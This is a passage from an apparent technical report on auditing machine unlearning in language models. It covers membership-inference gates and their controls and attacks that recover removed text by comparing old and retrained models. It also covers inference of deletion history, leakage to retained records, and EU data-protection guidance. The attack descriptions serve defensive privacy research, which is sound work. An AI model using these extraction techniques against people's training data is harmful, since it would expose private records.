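A common shortcut for computing exposure can give slightly negative scores. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) describes how evaluators rank a canary among n strings kept out of training. If the canary comes after all of them, its rank is n + 1 and its exposure is log₂(n) − log₂(n + 1). This is −0.14 bits with ten comparison strings and reaches its minimum of −1 with one, so an average of −1.82 is still impossible.

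The README for zepharaai's *Deterministic Right-to-Forget (RTF) Microbenchmark*, the code published with the paper, lists a column for mean exposure but gives no formula. The reported exposure may be a difference between log-probabilities, since such a difference can take any negative value. In that case, the gate would compare the score with a threshold meant for a different scale, and −1.82 would pass any threshold above zero.

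Even with the right formula, a threshold needs to be set against the exposure of canaries the model never saw. Jagielski calculates that the mean exposure of these canaries is about 1.44 bits, higher than their median of 1, because a few rank very high by luck. A gate that required the mean of many canaries to be below 1 bit would therefore reject most models produced by exact retraining. X leaves the thresholds to be set on separate validation data and gives no values.

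### Testing the test first

Gulati and Wunder design their audit around the problem X's run exposed. Before they use a membership test to judge any approximate method, they run it on an exactly retrained model. If the retrained model fails, they discard the comparison.

They tried this on two benchmarks, ArxivMIA and BookMIA, with two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records for six passes, then trained another from the same starting point without 200 of those records. They repeated this with three random seeds. They scored membership by base calibration, the ratio of a record's loss after fine-tuning to its loss under the base model. For the controls, they first used 300 records labelled as non-members in the benchmark.

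The average AUC over the three seeds had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. These are the results after exact retraining:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

ArxivMIA passed with both models, and BookMIA failed with both. A low ratio suggests a record was in the training data, and an AUC near zero means the removed records mostly had lower ratios than the controls. On BookMIA, records left out of the retrained model's fine-tuning still looked like members. This is probably because the removed and retained passages came from the same group of books, so training on the 800 retained passages also lowered the loss on the other 200. The benchmark's non-members come from different, newer books.

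Gulati and Wunder then replaced the controls for Qwen with 300 unused passages from the same group as the removed ones. The AUC after exact retraining rose from 0.257 to 0.523, inside the band. They chose this comparison after seeing the failure and did not repeat it with Llama, so they present it as support for their explanation only in Qwen's case.

Testing only the base model would not have revealed the mismatch, because its AUC was about 0.46 on both benchmarks. The difference appeared only after fine-tuning on passages from one of the two groups.

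Where the developer has suitable records, finding better controls is the best remedy. The developer could instead keep the original controls and centre the band on 0.122, the score for a perfect removal. MUSE does something similar when it divides by the retrained model's AUC. However, the removed records already rank below most of the controls, so if the model had kept more of them, the AUC could fall by only another 0.122 at most.

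### Joint criteria for each model

A membership score near 0.5 is still not enough, because an update can reach it by damaging the model. Gulati and Wunder therefore add a measure of how selectively the update changed the model. For any set of records,

targeted shift = (loss after update − loss before update) / (forget-set loss after exact retraining − forget-set loss before update)

On the forget set, 0 means the update did not change the loss on average, and 1 means it raised the loss as much as exact retraining did. On the retain set, the result should be close to 0.

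Suppose the removed conversations have an average loss of 2.60 before the update and 2.90 after exact retraining. If the update raises their average loss to 2.80, the targeted shift is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. If it also raises the average loss on retained conversations from 2.60 to 2.65, the shift for those conversations is 0.05/0.30, or 0.17.

An updated model passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

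- Its membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its targeted shift is at least 0.50 on the forget set and between −0.20 and 0.20 on the retain set.
- Its perplexity is at most 1.10 times its earlier value, both on the retain set and on separate test records. This allows the loss to rise by at most 0.095.
- The update ran without numerical errors and without a loss above 20 on any batch.

The example would pass the shift conditions, and its perplexity on retained conversations would rise by only 5%. The gate sets no upper limit on the shift on the forget set, so an update that raised the loss on removed conversations to 4.50 would also pass that condition, with a score of 6.3. Only the membership test could detect that the loss had risen too far.

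Gulati and Wunder also measured how much the loss on the removed records changes for other reasons:

| Comparison with the original fine-tuned model | Targeted shift, ArxivMIA | Targeted shift, BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained again on all the data with new random choices | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Trained further on 200 new records | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Exactly retrained | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exactly retrained, then trained on the new records | 0.911 | 0.947 |

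Ordinary maintenance moved the average loss on ArxivMIA 13% of the way towards the loss after exact retraining, although nobody had removed any data. So if the retailer regularly trains its model on new conversations, a small rise in the loss on the customer's conversation is not evidence that a removal method worked. A threshold of 0.50 is well above the 0.13 that maintenance produced.

### Every approximate method failed

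The main test was on ArxivMIA with Llama, where the membership comparison was valid. Exact retraining met every condition with all three seeds. Gulati and Wunder then tried many settings of three approximate methods: gradient ascent alternating with ordinary training on the retain set, NPO with retain-set training, and SCRUB. Each method could make up to 100 updates, while retraining took 150. No setting passed, because weak gradient ascent changed the model too little, stronger gradient ascent damaged it, and NPO and SCRUB never met all the conditions at once.

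Some badly damaged models would have passed a gate that used only a membership test. In one series of seven gradient-ascent strengths, four produced an average AUC inside the band, but perplexity on retained records rose by a factor of about 13 at the least damaging of the four and about 49 million at the most damaging. The smallest increase corresponds to a rise in loss of about 2.5, which would take the loss on a retained conversation from 2.60 to 5.1.

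The same thing happened on BookMIA with the repaired controls. A strong gradient-ascent setting had an AUC of 0.501, closer to chance than exact retraining at 0.523, but its model failed the utility test with all three seeds and collapsed with two of them. A developer who chose the model with the AUC closer to 0.5 would therefore have deployed the one that failed the utility test.

Averaging over seeds can also make a setting appear to pass when no individual model does. At one intermediate strength, the average shift and average perplexity both met the conditions, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. Gulati and Wunder therefore approve a setting only if the model from every seed passes.

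The paper limits its conclusion to the settings tested and does not claim that the methods can never work. Both models were small, and all the fine-tuning used adapters. Exact retraining took 150 optimisation steps and the original fine-tuning took 186, so part of the difference between the retrained model and the original fine-tuned one may come from the shorter training. The audit also used only one membership score, and a stronger attack or an extraction test might find traces of the removed data in a model that passes.

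### The band and the size of the request

Gulati and Wunder call the band from 0.45 to 0.55 an engineering tolerance, not a statistical test. Its effect depends heavily on the number of removed records. With 200 removed records and 300 suitable controls, the AUC after a perfect removal has a standard deviation of about 0.026 and falls outside the band about 6% of the time. If three independent runs must all pass, a perfect method has about a 16% chance of failing.

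With 20 removed records, the AUC would fall outside the band about 45% of the time even after a perfect removal. With one record, the AUC is the share of controls that score below that record. After a perfect removal, every value from 0 to 1 is about equally likely, so the model would fail nine times out of ten.

The retailer therefore can't apply this gate directly to a single customer's request. It can use the gate to approve a removal method on a trial set of 200 conversations, but it still needs a record-level test for the customer's own conversation.

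### When removed records are rare

An auditor may also want to identify which records the developer removed, for example to check that the developer processed the right ones. Suppose a test flags 99% of removed records and 1% of the others. Among 100 removed records and 10,000 others, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 100, so only about half of its flags would be right.

The share of flags that are right is called precision:

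precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of records that the developer removed, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here π is 1/101, which gives a precision of 49.7%. If half of all the records had been removed, the same test would have a precision of 99%. The AUC would be identical in both cases, because it does not depend on how rare the removed records are.

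Gulati and Wunder applied this formula to tests for distinguishing removed records from retained ones after exact retraining. Their two best tests compare the model before and after the removal, with AUCs between 0.994 and 0.9999. At one removed record per 100 others, the projected precision was only 37% to 79%. One uses only the change in each record's loss. The other also uses gradients and takes about 60% longer per record, but it was not consistently better.

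The projections assume that the two error rates stay the same when removed records become rarer. When a test made no false alarms, Gulati and Wunder cautiously assumed a false-positive rate of one divided by the number of retained records they had scored. They scored at most 800 such records, so even a test that made no mistakes would have a projected precision of no more than 89%. Showing higher precision would take more retained records.

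### Two controls for every gate

A gate has to reject a model that still holds the data and accept one that never had it. Before judging an approximate method, the developer can check both by running the gate on the original model, where the attack should succeed (the positive control), and on an exactly retrained model, which should pass (the negative control). X's gate failed the negative control, and X did not run the positive one. For Gulati and Wunder, exact retraining is the negative control, and the model that they trained again on all the data is a positive control for the targeted shift. That model's shift is near 0, so it fails as it should.

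Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, use both controls to evaluate attacks. A reliable attack should classify the forget set as training data for the original model but not for the retrained one. This test needs no unlearning method, so a failure can only come from the attack or the data.

The positive control matters because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. Chen and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers fine-tuned from a pretrained model. An attack based on how uncertain the model's predictions were was right 82% of the time on the classifiers trained from scratch and 58% on the fine-tuned ones. The accuracy of another attack, which sets a different threshold for each image, fell only from 81% to 73%. An older attack's accuracy fell from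 71% to 50%, the same as guessing. An auditor who relied on the older attack would approve any removal from the fine-tuned classifier.

Sun and colleagues call it "illusory forgetting" when an auditor mistakes a failed attack for proof that the model has forgotten. They argue that this mistake is unavoidable with membership tests, because a removed record differs from one that was never in the training data. Their mathematics supports only a weaker claim, that the upper limit on the auditor's error grows with the mismatch between the records used to build the attack and the removed ones. A higher limit allows more error but doesn't prove that the error occurs.

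Their experiments make a stronger case for the negative control. They exactly retrained an image classifier without 10% of its training images and measured what share of the removed images each audit counted as forgotten. LiRA counted 87%, their adaptation of RULI 74%, and a comparison of the model's outputs before and after the removal 5%. Random guessing gave 54%. The best version of their own measure gave 94%, so a gate that required 95% would have rejected exact retraining under all of these audits.

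A forgetting rate therefore means little without the rate for a retrained model under the same audit. Under Sun and colleagues' measure, SCRUB scored 78% in the same setting. Exact retraining scored lower than that under RULI, but 94% under Sun and colleagues' measure.

A developer who trains only one control model of each kind could easily miss how unreliable an unlearning score is. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with the information in TOFU's forget set and 30 without it. They varied the form of the information, for example by presenting it as biographies or paraphrases, and gave the second group similar texts about other things. They checked how well common unlearning scores could separate the two groups. The score for overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones had an AUC of 0.79, which means that in about one in five pairs with one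 model from each group, the model that had never seen the information scored higher.

Both controls are also extreme cases, so a gate that handles them correctly may still pass a partial removal. The retailer can test for this by training another model without 100 of the 200 conversations in its trial set. If that model passes the gate as a removal of all 200, the gate is too lenient for approximate methods, which may well leave a similar amount behind.

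## When the removal or the audit itself reveals the data

Exact retraining is a sound standard for removal as long as people can query only the retrained model, but some may also have the old one. If the retailer changed nothing except the forget set, any systematic difference between the two models comes from the removed conversations. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, showed that an attacker can use this difference to recover more of the removed text than from the old model alone. They presented the paper at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

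### What two versions reveal together

Suppose the old model has partly memorised an order number from a conversation. At one position it gives the true digit, 7, a probability of 0.30 and a wrong digit, 1, a probability of 0.35, so an attacker with only this model would guess 1. The model retrained without that conversation gives 7 a probability of 0.10 and 1 a probability of 0.36. An attacker with both models can see that removing the conversation cut the probability of 7 by two-thirds but barely changed the probability of 1, so 7 is the better guess.

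The attacker needs token probabilities from both models and the beginning of the removed record. For a medical file, that could be a patient's name and date of birth. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, then retrained each from the same starting point without 10% of the data. They gave the attack the first half of each removed text, or the question in TOFU's case, and counted only exact reproductions of the rest:

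| Removed data | Retrained model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU's invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU's invented authors, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14% | 21% |

A language model wrote the medical records in the format that doctors use for visit notes, so no real patient was involved.

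Removing the medical records and retraining the model cut the extraction rate on those records from 14% to zero for attackers who had only the new model, but raised it from 14% to 21% for attackers who had also kept the old one. The increase was smaller when the old model had already memorised the text well, because there was less left to recover.

The attack is most realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Wu and colleagues argue that it also applies to a model behind an interface if the attacker saved its token probabilities before the removal. But saved probabilities are less useful than a saved model, because they cover only the continuations that the attacker tried. If the comparison points to a digit outside those continuations, the attacker can no longer get the old model's probabilities for what comes after it.

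Approximate unlearning helped the attacker less than exact retraining did. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the rate with both models was between 7.3% and 9.0% for six approximate methods and 12.0% for exact retraining. The approximate methods damaged the model in other ways, which made the comparison less clear.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed lowered the extraction rate only slightly. Adding noise during retraining worked better, but with enough noise to make the attack little more effective than using the old model alone, the retrained model performed barely better on the retained data than a model with no fine-tuning.

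### Membership and deletion history

A model can reveal that it was trained on a record, or that an earlier version was and somebody then had the record removed. This deletion history may itself be sensitive. If the customer had written to a debt adviser instead of a retailer, the deletion history would show that she had needed advice and wanted the record of it removed.

An exactly retrained model, examined alone, does not reveal the deletion, because its training never involved the record. Approximate unlearning usually trains on the record to suppress it, which can leave a trace. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, built a test called FUMA to find such traces. They produced 258 updated versions of Llama 2 7B, most of which had unlearned a single question and its answer. The attacker gets an updated model and a list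 of questions without answers, and must pick the question that the developer removed.

The team's version of the paper on a Stanford course site, *FUMA* by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, gives the results by level of access:

| What the attacker has | Possible questions | Right first guess | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5 | 22.5% | 20% |
| Token probabilities | 5 | at most 22.7% | 20% |
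| Token probabilities from before and after the update | 5 | 49.3% | 20% |
| Weights after the update | 5 | 99% | 20% |
| Weights after the update | 1,000 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Weights after the update, and no short list | 2,878 | 90% | 0.03% |

The 99% result depends heavily on how the researchers performed the removal. They put the whole update into an adapter and kept it separate from the model's own weights. The attack measures how strongly each question's gradient affects the adapter compared with the rest of the model. When they averaged the gradient over all layers instead, the attack was right about 40% of the time. Merging the adapter into the model before release would make the two harder to tell apart, although the study did not test this. The updates were also unusually long, with 600 passes over one question, because shorter ones often failed to suppress the answer.

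The attacker also knows that the developer removed exactly one question on the list. The study therefore measures how well the attack ranks candidates, but not how often it would report a removal when the developer had removed none of them. Someone who wants to know whether a particular customer asked for erasure needs that false-positive rate.

Without the weights, the attacker did little better than chance unless the old model was also available. Du and colleagues also attacked text models. They compared the models' answers before and after approximate unlearning and could infer which texts had been removed. With the weights, they could reconstruct some of the removed text.

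### People who did not ask for anything

A removal can also increase the risk for people whose records stay. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding called the privacy onion effect. Researchers scored each training record by how often the LiRA attack identified it, removed the most exposed records and scored the rest again. Some records that had been safe were now vulnerable, much as peeling an onion exposes the next layer.

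This may be because a record's exposure depends on what else is in the training data. If only two customers complained about a particular hearing aid, each conversation makes the other less unusual. Once the retailer removes one, the model can learn about that product only from the other.

Exact retraining does not prevent this. A model trained without the first conversation carries a stronger trace of the second, so an updated model that matches it perfectly will too. An audit that uses exact retraining as its reference will therefore pass the model. To detect the effect, the auditor has to run membership tests on the retained records before and after the removal.

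Fu and colleagues looked for a similar effect across whole retain sets. They retrained image classifiers without the removed images and ran a standard membership attack. These are the shares of retained images that it correctly identified as training data:

| Image collection | Before removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 76.0% | 82.6% |
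| TinyImageNet | 72.3% | 83.4% |

The table gives true-positive rates without the matching false-positive rates. An attack that labelled more images as members after retraining, seen and unseen alike, would produce the same pattern, so the table alone does not prove that the retained images became easier to tell from unseen ones.

Their own attack provides better evidence, because it has to sort images into removed, retained and never used. It compares the predictions of the old and new models. On TinyImageNet, it sorted 95.6% of images correctly when the developer had split the training data into parts and retrained only the affected ones. The researchers also tested one language model, but most of their evidence comes from images. Hiding the probabilities, training with dropout and training with differential privacy all weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Dropout gave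 the best balance between protection and accuracy.

The attacker could even be the person who requested the removal. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that this person has a good reason to query the model before and after the removal, to check that the provider complied. The same queries can reveal who else is in the training data. In their image classifiers, a removal changed predictions less for retained images than for unseen ones, because the model had memorised the retained images. A stable prediction therefore suggests that a record is still in the training data. The attack assumes that the requester knows how the provider trains and updates its models and can train similar ones.

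### The privacy cost of an outside audit

Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, argue that this problem affects any audit that relies only on querying the model. They consider a model owner who may have carried out only part of the removal, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retained data. The auditor knows the forget set, can train similar models, and receives the model's probabilities with a little random noise added.

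The proof covers models trained to the minimum of a convex loss. In such a model, leaving out a record shifts the weights in a direction that can be calculated from the record's gradient. If the owner has done only 60% of the update that removes the forget set, 40% of that shift remains. Adding or leaving out one retained record also shifts the weights in its own direction. When the two directions overlap, a query that detects the unfinished removal also responds to whether the retained record was in the training data.

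For a large training set, Tang and colleagues summarise the trade-off as

auditor's advantage ≥ κ × (1 − α − α′)

Here α is the chance that the audit passes a partial removal, and α′ is the chance that it rejects a complete one. The advantage is how much better than guessing the auditor can tell whether a particular retained record was used. The factor κ, capped at 1, is larger when the retained record resembles the forget set and smaller when the forget set is large:

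κ = (overlap of the two directions × influence of the retained record) / (unfinished share of the removal × influence of the forget set)

If both error rates are 5% and κ is 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.18. Starting from even odds, the auditor would be right about the record at least 59% of the time. Tang and colleagues get a κ of about 0.2 for the most exposed retained records when the forget set is at most a tenth of the data. For most records in their experiment, the overlap was close to zero, so the formula guarantees almost no leakage about them. The result therefore applies to a minority of people, those whose records resemble the removed ones.

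The formula also omits some error terms that the full theorem subtracts, which the paper treats as negligible for large training sets. But with a fixed number of queries and a fixed amount of noise, the guaranteed leakage shrinks at least as fast as one of these terms as the training set grows, so a large training set is not enough to make the bound informative. Whether the bound is informative also depends on the size of the constant in that term, which the theorem does not specify. In simulations with small convex models, the measured leakage exceeded the simplified bound, so the experiments support the trade-off better than the theorem alone does.

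The proof does not cover neural networks. Tang and colleagues tested two kinds, one trained on shopping records and one on images, but did not test language models. With more queries, the auditor became better at both catching partial removals and identifying retained records. Ten random queries were enough to catch an owner who had done only a tenth of the removal.

### When the provider runs the audit

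The result matters little when a provider audits its own model. The retailer already knows which 999 conversations it kept, so it learns nothing about their membership from its own tests. A release gate like the one Gulati and Wunder designed can therefore use retained records freely. But the customer then has to trust the party that might have skipped the removal.

The privacy loss returns if the retailer gives the model's answers to an outsider. A pass or fail verdict reveals much less than the full list of queries and probabilities, and the theorem gives no minimum leakage for someone who sees only the verdict. Alternatively, the retailer can let the auditor see the training data under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor then has nothing left to infer about membership, but the retailer must trust the auditor with the conversations themselves.

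Tang and colleagues consider several technical remedies and find none sufficient alone. Adding more noise to the answers protects the retained records but makes the audit less accurate to the same degree, and an auditor can compensate with more queries. Allowing only queries that reveal nothing about the retained records would require knowing those records, so the choice of permitted queries would itself reveal information about them. The owner could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the removal procedure, but earlier work has found ways to forge some of these proofs, and disclosing gradients as evidence could let an auditor reconstruct training records. Tang and colleagues recommend combining private training, private unlearning and cryptographic proof, and say that designing a protocol that meets all the requirements is still an open problem.

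### GapWiden and GapVeil

Tiwary and colleagues try to give the provider evidence of a removal while hiding that evidence from users. Their first remedy, GapWiden, is the extra training described earlier. It also keeps the probabilities of retained records close to their old values, so the provider can show a clear difference between retained and removed records.

An attacker can use the same difference. When the update used gradient ascent, GapWiden raised the attacker's advantage (the distance of the AUC from 0.5) from 0.10 to 0.30. The second remedy, GapVeil, is meant to hide the difference. The original model drafts each reply, and the software compares the draft's probability under the original and updated models. If the gap is large, the software rejects the draft and tries again without the words that caused the gap.

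With GapVeil, the attacker's advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method tested. That is a large improvement for the worst methods, but the advantage against gradient ascent was only 0.10 to begin with, so the two remedies together did not protect it any better.

They also require the provider to keep the original model in service, with everything the customer wanted removed still in it, and to run two models for every reply. The effect on retained data depends on how closely that data resembles the forget set. On TOFU, with 10% of the data removed, the average score for retained performance rose from 0.63 to 0.96. On MUSE's news articles, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because GapVeil often misclassified harmless replies about retained articles as removed content. A retailer whose conversations all concern the same products could easily have the same problem.

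Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights of either model might be able to use the gap to extract the removed data. They assume the weights stay secret and say applying the method to open-weight models would carry severe privacy risks.

A large gap shows the customer only that the update singled out her conversation, not that the removal worked. She also has to trust the provider's measurement of the gap.

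### Old weights and audit records

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. If it publishes a version retrained without a customer's conversation, new users get a model that lacks it, but anyone who kept the old version can compare the two to infer what was removed. Withholding the new version would prevent that comparison, but everyone would keep using the model trained on the conversation. Publishing is usually the better choice, because the comparison takes some skill and knowledge of the record, whereas the old model can reveal the conversation to any user.

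The developer has to provide the stronger protection before the first release, by training the original model with differential privacy. The guarantee for a removed record then holds even against someone who has both versions, because the exactly retrained model does not depend on that record. A retained record influences both models, so its ε can double. The guarantee is useful only if the original ε was small, and it is still weaker for details repeated across records.

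A retailer that serves its model through an interface has more control. It can withdraw the old version when the new one goes live and stop returning token probabilities. It should also find the copies that engineers keep for emergencies, since restoring one would bring the removed data back. The audit needs the old checkpoint to compute the scores before the update, so the retailer can keep it under restricted access until the audit is over and then delete it.

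The audit's own files need the same care, because a table of losses for each conversation, before and after the update, shows who was in the training data and who asked for their data to be removed. The customer can reasonably receive the result for her own record, and an outside auditor may need the full table. For the public, the retailer can describe the method, the thresholds and the results on canaries, which belong to no real customer. Even a summary can identify someone if the forget set contains only one person's data.

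## What European regulators and courts ask for

A retailer that has removed a customer's conversation from its model under Article 17 of the GDPR may have to defend the result to a regulator. European authorities have mostly dealt with the earlier question of whether a model contains personal data at all. If it doesn't, the model is anonymous and running it falls outside the GDPR. The main text on this is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The EDPB adopted it in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

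### When a model counts as anonymous

Some models can never be anonymous under the Opinion, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For a model not designed to give out personal data to count as anonymous, the EDPB sets two conditions, which apply to every person in the training data. The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of getting it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

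Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology, what else an attacker might know, and how the developer releases the model. Authorities should also consider people who get access without permission, and direct access to the weights even if the public can use the model only through a chat window. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

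The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood. Suppose a customer's phone number has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each time someone sends a certain prompt. The chance that it has appeared at least once is one in 10,000 after 100 attempts, but 63% after a million. Whether the likelihood is insignificant therefore depends on how many attempts an authority considers reasonable, which the Opinion leaves to be decided case by case. Because the conditions apply to every person, an average score such as the AUC cannot show that they are met.

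Anonymity is also a different standard from exact retraining. Retraining a model without the customer's conversation removes that conversation perfectly, but the new model may still leak phone numbers from the other 999 and so not be anonymous. A model that differs from a retrained one might still count as anonymous, for example if a test on 2,000 removed records finds a clear trace of the group but identifies no one in it.

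### The attacks a developer should test

The Opinion lists attacks that a developer's tests could cover. It defines few of them, so matching them to tests for language models takes some interpretation:

| Attack named by the EDPB | Closest test for a language model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Compare the record's loss with those of control records, or run LiRA | Token probabilities, plus reference models for LiRA |
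| Attribute inference | Hide one detail of a record and rank the true value among the alternatives, as the exposure score does | Token probabilities |
| Regurgitation of training data | Ask ordinary questions, and give the model the start of a record to continue | Replies |
| Exfiltration | Try to extract records with unusual prompts or further training | Replies, or the ability to fine-tune |
| Model inversion | Work backwards from the model's outputs or activations to the text behind them | Token probabilities, often weights |
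| Reconstruction | Rebuild a record from weights, gradients or two versions of the model | Weights or both versions |

The categories overlap. For example, the form for companies that want to try the French regulator's testing software treats model inversion and reconstruction as the same thing.

The EDPB warns that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The warning is sound, but the Opinion does not ask for control records, a maximum false-positive rate or proof that the attack works on a model known to have memorised something. Tests for attribute inference especially need control records, because a model can guess some details without having memorised them. The Opinion's footnotes cite both the LiRA paper and a paper by Zhang and colleagues on why membership tests cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. The EDPB does not discuss how to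 reconcile the two papers.

### Documentation and corrective measures

An authority examining a claim that a model is anonymous will ask for the developer's documentation. The EDPB expects this to include risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice and the measures taken at each stage of the model's life. It also expects a record of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. It suggests reporting measures of how likely re-identification is and the ratio of training data to parameters.

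If the files don't show that the developer took effective measures, the authority may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. A developer can therefore be in breach even if nobody has extracted anything from its model. The retailer therefore has reason to keep records of the audit's method and results after it deletes the old checkpoint.

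When an authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can impose a fine or temporarily restrict processing. It can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. Any order must be proportionate, which depends on the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. Authorities may consider that the developer can fix the problem by retraining. A retailer would struggle to argue that retraining on 999 conversations is infeasible, but the developer of a large base model might have a strong case.

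The Opinion mentions unlearning among the extra safeguards a developer can offer, not as a standard for erasure. One safeguard lets people report that a model has memorised their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques. Another is further training that tries "to remove or suppress personal data". Removing data and suppressing it are very different results, as the experiments on refusals and hidden answers showed, and the EDPB does not explain how to distinguish them.

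The retailer also has duties regarding the base model it took from another company. If that model contains personal data, the retailer should carry out an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not affect its later use. This gives developers a strong incentive to claim anonymity, but the EDPB says a claim alone is not enough.

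### Hamburg's case that a model stores no personal data

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached a very different conclusion. It argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model as such never stores personal data. On this view, people can still demand that a chatbot's outputs be corrected or erased, but these rights do not apply to the model itself. The retailer would have to stop its chatbot from giving out the customer's number, and an output filter might be enough.

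The Hamburg authority's argument starts from how models process text. A typical tokeniser splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments identifies anyone, and the model stores only numbers that describe how fragments relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property, but the Hamburg authority sees no such link in tokens or weights. It also cites the Danish authority, which compares a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

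The EDPB does not consider a model anonymous if someone can obtain personal data used in training from it by reasonably likely means, even if the data is inaccurate. Such data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even if it is encoded in a form that only software can read. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that a model that has memorised personal data could itself be personal data, and that publishing information about someone does not end its legal protection.

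The token argument is weak because it would apply to almost any digital file. A text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which identifies anyone alone. A file or model can identify someone if it preserves the order of those numbers. When a model ranks a planted nine-digit number first among a billion possibilities, its weights clearly hold information about that number. HmbBfDI is right that no key can restore the whole training set from a model, as one can with an encrypted file, but the customer's concern is whether even one conversation can be recovered.

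Hamburg's points about extraction are stronger. The authority argues that a model may produce text that matches its training data by coincidence. It also argues that extraction attacks may not count as reasonably likely means, because successful ones take so much expertise and effort and might even break German criminal law. Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on their attack on ChatGPT, but the authority replies that this figure covers only the queries, not the researchers' time and skill or the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results.

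That reply is more convincing when a stranger is searching for anyone's data than when someone is looking for a particular record. A customer can recognise her own phone number without nine terabytes of text to check it against, and the retailer already has its training data. The cost of an attack can justify concluding that a particular model is anonymous, but not a rule for all models.

### The CNIL's procedure and PANAME

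France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the Opinion into a procedure. Its guidance page *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, dated 5 January 2026, tells anyone who trains a model on personal data to analyse whether the GDPR applies to it. Developers first look for warning signs, such as names and addresses in the data, rare or duplicated records, overfitting, many parameters for the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. Fine-tuning on personal data and the ability to generate text are also warning signs. The absence of these signs does not prove that a model is safe. The retailer's model has several of them, so it needs attack tests, as do most models trained on personal data.

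The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on pseudonymised medical reports, and simple prompts extract personal data from the public text used in the original training. The hospital can then stop and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or continue with harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. The choice affects which safeguards it needs. Stopping early saves work without understating the risk, because the hospital has to assume the worst about anything it has not tested.

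The guidance also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. Even if a model contains personal data, filters and access limits may make extraction through the system so unlikely that using the system falls outside the GDPR. The provider must always test this by attacking the system. The retailer would leave its output filter on during these tests, unlike in a removal audit.

Providers should also repeat the analysis as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. The provider may not be at fault if its analysis was thorough and nobody could have foreseen the new attack. In serious cases, though, the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

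Many companies lack the expertise for such tests, and most published attack code was written for experiments. CNIL's *PANAME* (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) describes an 18-month project that began in June 2025 to address these problems. The CNIL is working with the French cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital platform regulation and a research programme led by the computer-science institute Inria. They are building a software library for testing models and plan to release some or all of it as open source.

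CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies and public bodies to try the library without pay from April 2026. The application form asks whether they can provide access to losses, gradients and other internal values, and whether they can supply shadow models for membership attacks. A library cannot run most of the tests in the table from a chatbot's replies alone. Participants may not base decisions about individuals on the results, so they could not use the trial to settle the customer's request.

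PANAME is meant to help determine whether the GDPR applies to a model, not whether a removal has worked. CNIL has announced further recommendations on models that are not anonymous and on open-source models.

### Erasure in practice, and the Digital Omnibus

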